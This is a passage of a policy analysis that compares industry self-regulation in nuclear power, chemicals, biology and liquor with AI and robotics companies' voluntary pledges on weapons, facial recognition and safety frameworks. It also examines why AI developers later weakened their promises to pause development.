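INPO's record also includes at least one serious failure. In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports that NRC officials had held back an emergency order to shut the plant for inspection, partly to avoid hurting it financially. INPO's inspections had not prevented the damage either, though the organization was by then 22 years old.

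Critics had long suspected that the NRC deferred to the industry. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself." According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board consists of senior utility executives. INPO's independence therefore depends on their willingness to let it criticise them.

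### The four cases compared

| | DNA pause | Liquor advertising ban | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members promised | To postpone two types of experiment | To keep advertisements off radio and television | To follow codes on pollution and safety | To meet shared standards for running plants |
| Who could gain by defecting | A laboratory that published first | A distiller that advertised alone | A company that skipped costly improvements | A utility that saved on training or maintenance |
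| How others could tell | Published papers | The advertisements themselves | Companies' own reports, with outside audits from 2005 | Regular inspections by staff and peers |
| Penalty | Colleagues' disapproval | None that worked | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Embarrassment before other executives, higher premiums and referral to the regulator |
| Government role | The NIH wrote guidelines at the scientists' request | None over distillers, but the FCC licensed stations | Pollution law, which grew to cover most of the codes | The NRC could shut a plant |
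| How it ended | A conference let most work resume after seven months | One company defected and the council gave up | It continues in a revised form | It continues |
| Result | Apparently full compliance | 48 years without liquor advertisements on television, but plenty for beer | No benefit found for pollution; probably fewer accidents | Probably safer plants, though INPO's share of the credit is uncertain |

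### What AI developers have in common with these groups

AI developers most resemble the nuclear utilities in their small number and partly shared reputation. Only a few companies build the leading models, fewer than the 26 utilities whose chief executives once met in INPO's private room. An accident at one company can also make customers wary of the others.

But the utilities had advantages that AI developers lack. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that regulation reduced competition among utilities. A company that supplied electricity to Ohio could lend its best engineers to a plant in Georgia without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and lending an engineer to a rival would expose knowledge that a competitor could use.

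The nuclear industry now faces this problem. Gallier asked Place whether competition among the companies designing new reactors made it harder for them to work with INPO. Place replied that the companies understandably wanted to protect their designs, and that INPO was negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them. INPO has had little contact with others, many of which are developing very small reactors. A new institute for AI would probably find it even harder to persuade competing companies to share information, since it would lack INPO's more than 40 years of experience.

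AI developers are more like the distillers because they also face competition from suppliers outside the agreement. Brewers advertised freely on television while Seagram and other distillers held back, and customers refused by an AI developer can turn to a model they can download. The distillers' ban eventually failed, but it lasted for decades because distillers could still sell whiskey in other ways. A general-purpose developer that refuses unsupervised dosing also has other sales to rely on, unlike a start-up that sells nothing else.

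The use of AI models is also harder to observe. An inspector can walk through a reactor, and King and Lenox had public data on toxic chemicals, but no comparable public record shows which hospitals use which model, or for what. Developers could publish test results and ask hospitals to report dangerous doses, which would at least let researchers find out whether the signatories' products caused less harm than others.

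Whether voluntary restraint would work also depends on the use. For dosing, the obvious enforcers are a health regulator, which could act as the NRC did, and malpractice insurers, which could charge hospitals more for using an untested product. Developers would still have to set up these arrangements. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon has the most power over developers and is also their customer. If an AI institute had reported to the Pentagon in February 2026 that a developer was refusing to support fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have punished the refusal instead of enforcing it.

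### How the results compare with government-backed standards

None of these groups could keep every unapproved product out of use, as the government does with prescription drugs and aircraft. An expelled chemical company could go on making chemicals, and a biologist could ignore Berg and colleagues without breaking any law. The two groups with the best results also had a public body ready to act. The NIH turned the biologists' rules into conditions for funding, and the NRC could close a plant that ignored INPO.

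King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know the industry well but do not belong to it. King later added that successful programmes often depend on impartial checks, together with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* argues that most companies in Responsible Care may comply voluntarily only if somebody forces the free riders to comply.

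The chemical industry allows a rough comparison of promises with outside pressure. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle that companies had been cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Some of this pressure was possible because the government made factories report their emissions, so anyone could look up how much a local plant released. Non-members had to report too, and they improved at least as fast as members. Public reporting alone might therefore do more than a declaration whose signatories do not publish their results.

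Voluntary restraint did have some advantages. The biologists stopped their riskiest experiments about two years before the NIH published its guidelines. INPO could lend a struggling plant experienced managers from other companies, while the NRC could mostly only give orders. INPO also looked at things the NRC does not usually examine, such as how well a utility's head office was run. Having a regulator does not guarantee safety, as the officials who hesitated over Davis-Besse showed.

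These cases give some support to joint declarations that quickly lead to a public standard, as the DNA pause did, and to inspections backed by a regulator. They give much less support to open-ended promises by members to police themselves.

### Why famous cases are a poor guide to the odds

These four cases are a biased sample. People remember Asilomar because the scientists paused their work and then resumed it in an orderly way, and they remember Seagram because it broke a ban that had lasted half a century. An agreement that three companies quietly dropped after six months would leave few records, and one they discussed but never signed might leave none.

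Industries that adopt voluntary codes are also unusual. Nash studied environmental codes written by American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that the public and the government saw as dangerous, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Companies in those industries start with bigger problems and have more to gain from looking responsible. A simple comparison with industries that have no code could therefore make the codes look less effective than they are, or more effective if the companies were already under pressure to improve.

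Some less famous cases of voluntary restraint turned out badly. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess many of their own risks. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". American power companies adopted a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and the federal government held off regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

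Other programmes have had better, or at least disputed, results. In the 33/50 Program, American companies volunteered to reduce their releases of certain toxic chemicals. The 2013 working paper by Vidovic and colleagues cites some studies that found the programme effective and others that did not. Two fairly good results among four well-known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating whether a declaration by AI developers would work.

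## What AI companies' shared promises have achieved

AI and robotics companies have been making public promises about their products since at least 2018. Most are general promises to test models and control risks. A few rule out a particular use, such as police facial recognition, and these are closer to a joint declaration. Companies have kept several of these, but customers could usually buy from another supplier.

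### The 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* reports that 150 companies and more than 2,400 individuals signed it.

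The number of companies that signed is misleading because it includes University College London and scientific societies, which had no weapons business to give up. Google DeepMind signed, but its parent company, Google, did not, and neither did the large arms manufacturers. Elon Musk and Google's Jeff Dean signed as individuals.

Signatories to the pledge agreed that nobody should ever delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, so they would remain bound even if a machine passed a reliability test. The pledge has no end date and formally remains in force, but nobody inspects the signatories for compliance.

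It is hard to say whether all the signatories have kept their pledge not to support weapons that choose and attack targets without a person authorising each attack. Google, which owns DeepMind, has had a Pentagon deal since at least May 2026. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each target, so a weapon could comply with it and still be one that DeepMind promised not to support. Musk's company xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard and entered its contest for autonomous drone software. Musk would be breaking the pledge if those drones chose and attacked targets without a person authorising each attack. Outsiders cannot check whether Google's or xAI's work for the Pentagon involves such weapons.

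Others have built such weapons anyway. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that autonomous drones probably first killed people two years ago, when a swarm of ten hit a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. He adds that autonomous drones killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia this July. There is no sign that a signatory supplied the drones, but the pledge did not bind the companies and armies that wanted such weapons.

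The signatories had also asked governments for laws against these weapons. Eight years later, in November 2026, governments were due to meet in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

### Police facial recognition in June 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each placed different restrictions on facial recognition within four days of one another, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd.

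| | IBM, 8 June | Amazon, 10 June | Microsoft, 11 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it ruled out | Selling general-purpose facial recognition to anyone | Police use of its face-matching service, Rekognition | Sales to US police departments, which it said it was not making anyway |
| What it left open | Systems built for one customer | Use by groups searching for trafficking victims and missing children | Sales to other customers; it did not mention federal agencies |
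| What would end it | Nothing stated | The end of one year, which Amazon hoped would give Congress time to act; from May 2021, "until further notice" | A national law grounded in human rights |
| Later record | Took a British government contract in 2023 that included face matching | Still in force in January 2024, according to Amazon | In 2024 also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition |

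The companies made these decisions in parallel rather than by agreement. Each announced its own terms, none made its decision depend on the others, and no evidence of a private understanding has emerged. Microsoft announced its position in an interview with its president, Brad Smith, after the other two companies had already acted. The companies were probably in something like an assurance game that week, since any company that kept selling to the police after the others stopped would have faced the protesters by itself.

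Inaccuracy was one of the main complaints against the technology. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in photographs. They misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Police use the technology for a different task, matching a face to a name. The companies could have set an accuracy standard for that task, but none did. Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for legislation, and Congress passed none in the year Amazon gave it.

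Amazon's 2021 extension of its moratorium on police use of face matching removed the end date and set no condition for lifting it. The moratorium has still lasted. In January 2024, the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images for things such as weapons. Amazon replied that the moratorium was still in place and covered only face matching by police departments in criminal investigations.

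IBM kept to the letter of its promise by relying on the term "general-purpose". The British contract, worth £54.7 million, was for a biometrics system that immigration and police officials would use. IBM said the system was not general-purpose and did not support mass surveillance. That may be right, but few readers of the 2020 announcement would have expected the contract.

The effect on supply was small, because the three companies were minor suppliers to the police. Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon. Specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia did not join them and kept selling to the police, and Clearview's chief executive said in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on its system. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant for a carjacking she had not committed, after software from another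 specialist, DataWorks Plus, produced a false match. Several cities and states restricted police use of the technology after June 2020, but San Francisco had banned such use a year earlier, so the companies can claim only part of the credit.

### Robot makers and customers who add weapons

In October 2022 six robotics companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", such as four-legged robots that can climb stairs, or the software that runs them. The six were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also promised not to help others weaponise the robots, and to review customers' plans where possible. *Six major tech companies pledge not to weaponize AI* (Micu, 2022) points out that the companies had yet to work out how they would stop customers from weaponising the robots.

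The companies made an exception for "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law, so Boston Dynamics could keep selling its robot dog, Spot, to police and fire departments for dangerous jobs.

Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells robot dogs to the military, did not sign the pledge. A year earlier, another company had displayed a Ghost robot with a rifle on its back at an army trade show, so customers who wanted an armed robot dog already knew where to buy one.

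Customers also put weapons on a signatory's products. In 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that defence reporters identified as a Unitree model. The next year Chinese soldiers displayed robot dogs carrying rifles during an exercise in Cambodia, and some of these also appeared to be Unitree's. Unitree has denied selling to China's military, which may be true, since anyone can buy its cheaper models online and attach a weapon. If so, its promise to review customers' plans achieved little. A company that sells through shops and resellers often doesn't know who its customers are, and neither does an AI developer that publishes its model for download.

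The six companies set no end date, so this pledge also formally remains in effect. There is no good evidence that any of the six has armed a robot itself, but armed robots exist anyway.

### Four general promises

The large AI developers have made broader joint promises at least four times since 2023. None of the four specifies a use that signatories will not supply. The table shows what each would require of a developer about to supply the overnight dosing firm.

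| Promise | Closest it comes to a particular use | Effect on the dosing sale |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | A duty to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | The developer might have to list unsupervised dosing as inappropriate, but could still sell |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A promise not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks the company cannot control | Probably none, because dosing errors are not the kind of catastrophe it covers |
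| White House accord, September 2026 | Controls on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Human accountability "where stakes are ultimate" | Somebody should answer for the doses, but the sale could go ahead |

**The 2023 White House commitments.** Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments in July 2023, and eight more companies made nearly identical ones that September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists the July commitments. In the sixth, the most relevant here, companies promised to publish a report with each important new model, covering its safety tests and any weaknesses that affect which uses are appropriate. A developer that took this seriously would tell a hospital if nobody had tested the model on unsupervised dosing.

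The July commitments cover only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company a little behind the leader would never have to report. In the September version, the White House instead compared each new model with the same company's previous best. This is stricter for most companies but still exempts a cheaper, weaker model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model. A software firm trying to keep costs down might well choose such a model for a hospital product.

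*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed about all eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, but outsiders can fairly judge a promise to report publicly by what companies have published.

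By their own terms, the commitments last until regulations cover substantially the same issues.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Each framework would set thresholds beyond which the company considered a severe risk intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

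Of the four promises, only this one could require a company to withhold something. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the promise applies to a whole model, whatever the customer wants it for. The evaluation organisation METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, well after that year's February deadline.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that a panel of seven outside reviewers found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+.

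The panel worked for the Future of Life Institute, which wants much stronger restraint, as do several of the reviewers. The panel's grades depend partly on judgment, but anyone can compare an old policy with a new one, and the companies' own documents support the finding about pauses.

Mistral, a French developer that signed in Seoul and received a failing grade, objected that the grading method penalises companies that publish their models for download. It told Axios that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is also a risk. This is a reasonable objection to a secret standard, but it would be weaker against a declaration with a published test.

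**The White House accord of September 2026.** Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon did not. Mascellino lists four steps that each company should take:

1. Set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
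3. Have an independent outsider assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The accord has no legal force, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could in principle produce a standard for one particular use.

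In early December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting. It is too early to judge compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with one.

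The steps could still be useful if they make managers listen to their staff. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' worries about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. A board committee that received those warnings directly might have acted on them.

The accord is unlikely to lead developers to withhold AI from weapons, though. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic over its red lines.

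King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, then drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. Most are statements that few people would dispute, such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense".

It is unclear who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) instead refers to "participants" from those companies and Amazon who contributed to the text. The foundation intended the principles as values and limits for judging new choices,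 not as a system of regulation.

The principle of human accountability comes closest to restricting a use. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), relying on a Politico report, describes guidance that people should be able to ask a human to reconsider any very serious decision involving AI that affects them, such as one about their health. This would help someone whose insurer had refused treatment, but it would do little for a patient who is asleep when the overnight product changes an antibiotic dose.

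### Why developers retreated from promises to pause

When a company weakens a promise, critics usually blame competition, while the company tends to reply that it has learned more since making the promise. Companies have given both reasons themselves.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if it could not make a more capable model safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under Google DeepMind's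 framework, whether the company adopts some safeguards depends partly on whether other developers adopt them.

All three companies refer to rivals' behaviour in their policies or explanations, so competition is more than a motive that critics attribute to them. They may still care about more than sales. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. That is possible, just as refusing to supply a hospital can backfire if the hospital switches to a worse product. But the argument would also be convenient for a company that just wanted to keep selling, so public statements can't show which motive a company has.

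There is also some evidence that companies have revised their promises honestly. They wrote their early promises before anyone knew how to measure the dangers described, and a promise to pause at a threshold is hard to keep if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because its tests could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, although they did not show that it had. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangers its framework tracks and said that it would handle the problem through its usage rules instead.

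The companies probably rewrote their thresholds in good faith as they learned more, but competition better explains why they gave up the pause. Learning alone would be expected to make some promises stricter and others looser, and rules on particular uses have moved in both directions. Microsoft extended its restriction on police facial recognition, and Anthropic removed an exemption from its rule on medical decisions. But the reviewers found that all four developers had loosened their promises to pause, as their models grew more powerful and the promises became more likely to put them at a disadvantage. Discovering that a danger is hard to measure could equally have been a reason to stop earlier, to leave a margin for error.

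Competition can also erode promises about how AI will be used. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that commitment in February 2025, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika of Google wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They also said, correctly, that the technology had changed a great deal since 2018, but they did not describe any finding that AI weapons had become safer.

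Promises seem to be harder to keep when more business is at stake, as the repeated-game model predicts. Amazon and Microsoft gave up few police customers and kept their restrictions for years. Google dropped its weapons principle as defence work was becoming a much larger business for AI companies. With so few cases, this evidence is only suggestive.

Developers who cite their rivals as the reason for retreating from their promises are in effect asking for a promise that binds the rivals too. In the Seoul commitments, 20 companies made the same promise, but each could set and later rewrite its own thresholds, so none could rely on the others to stop at the same point. A joint declaration on one use would need a single published standard that no signatory could change alone.
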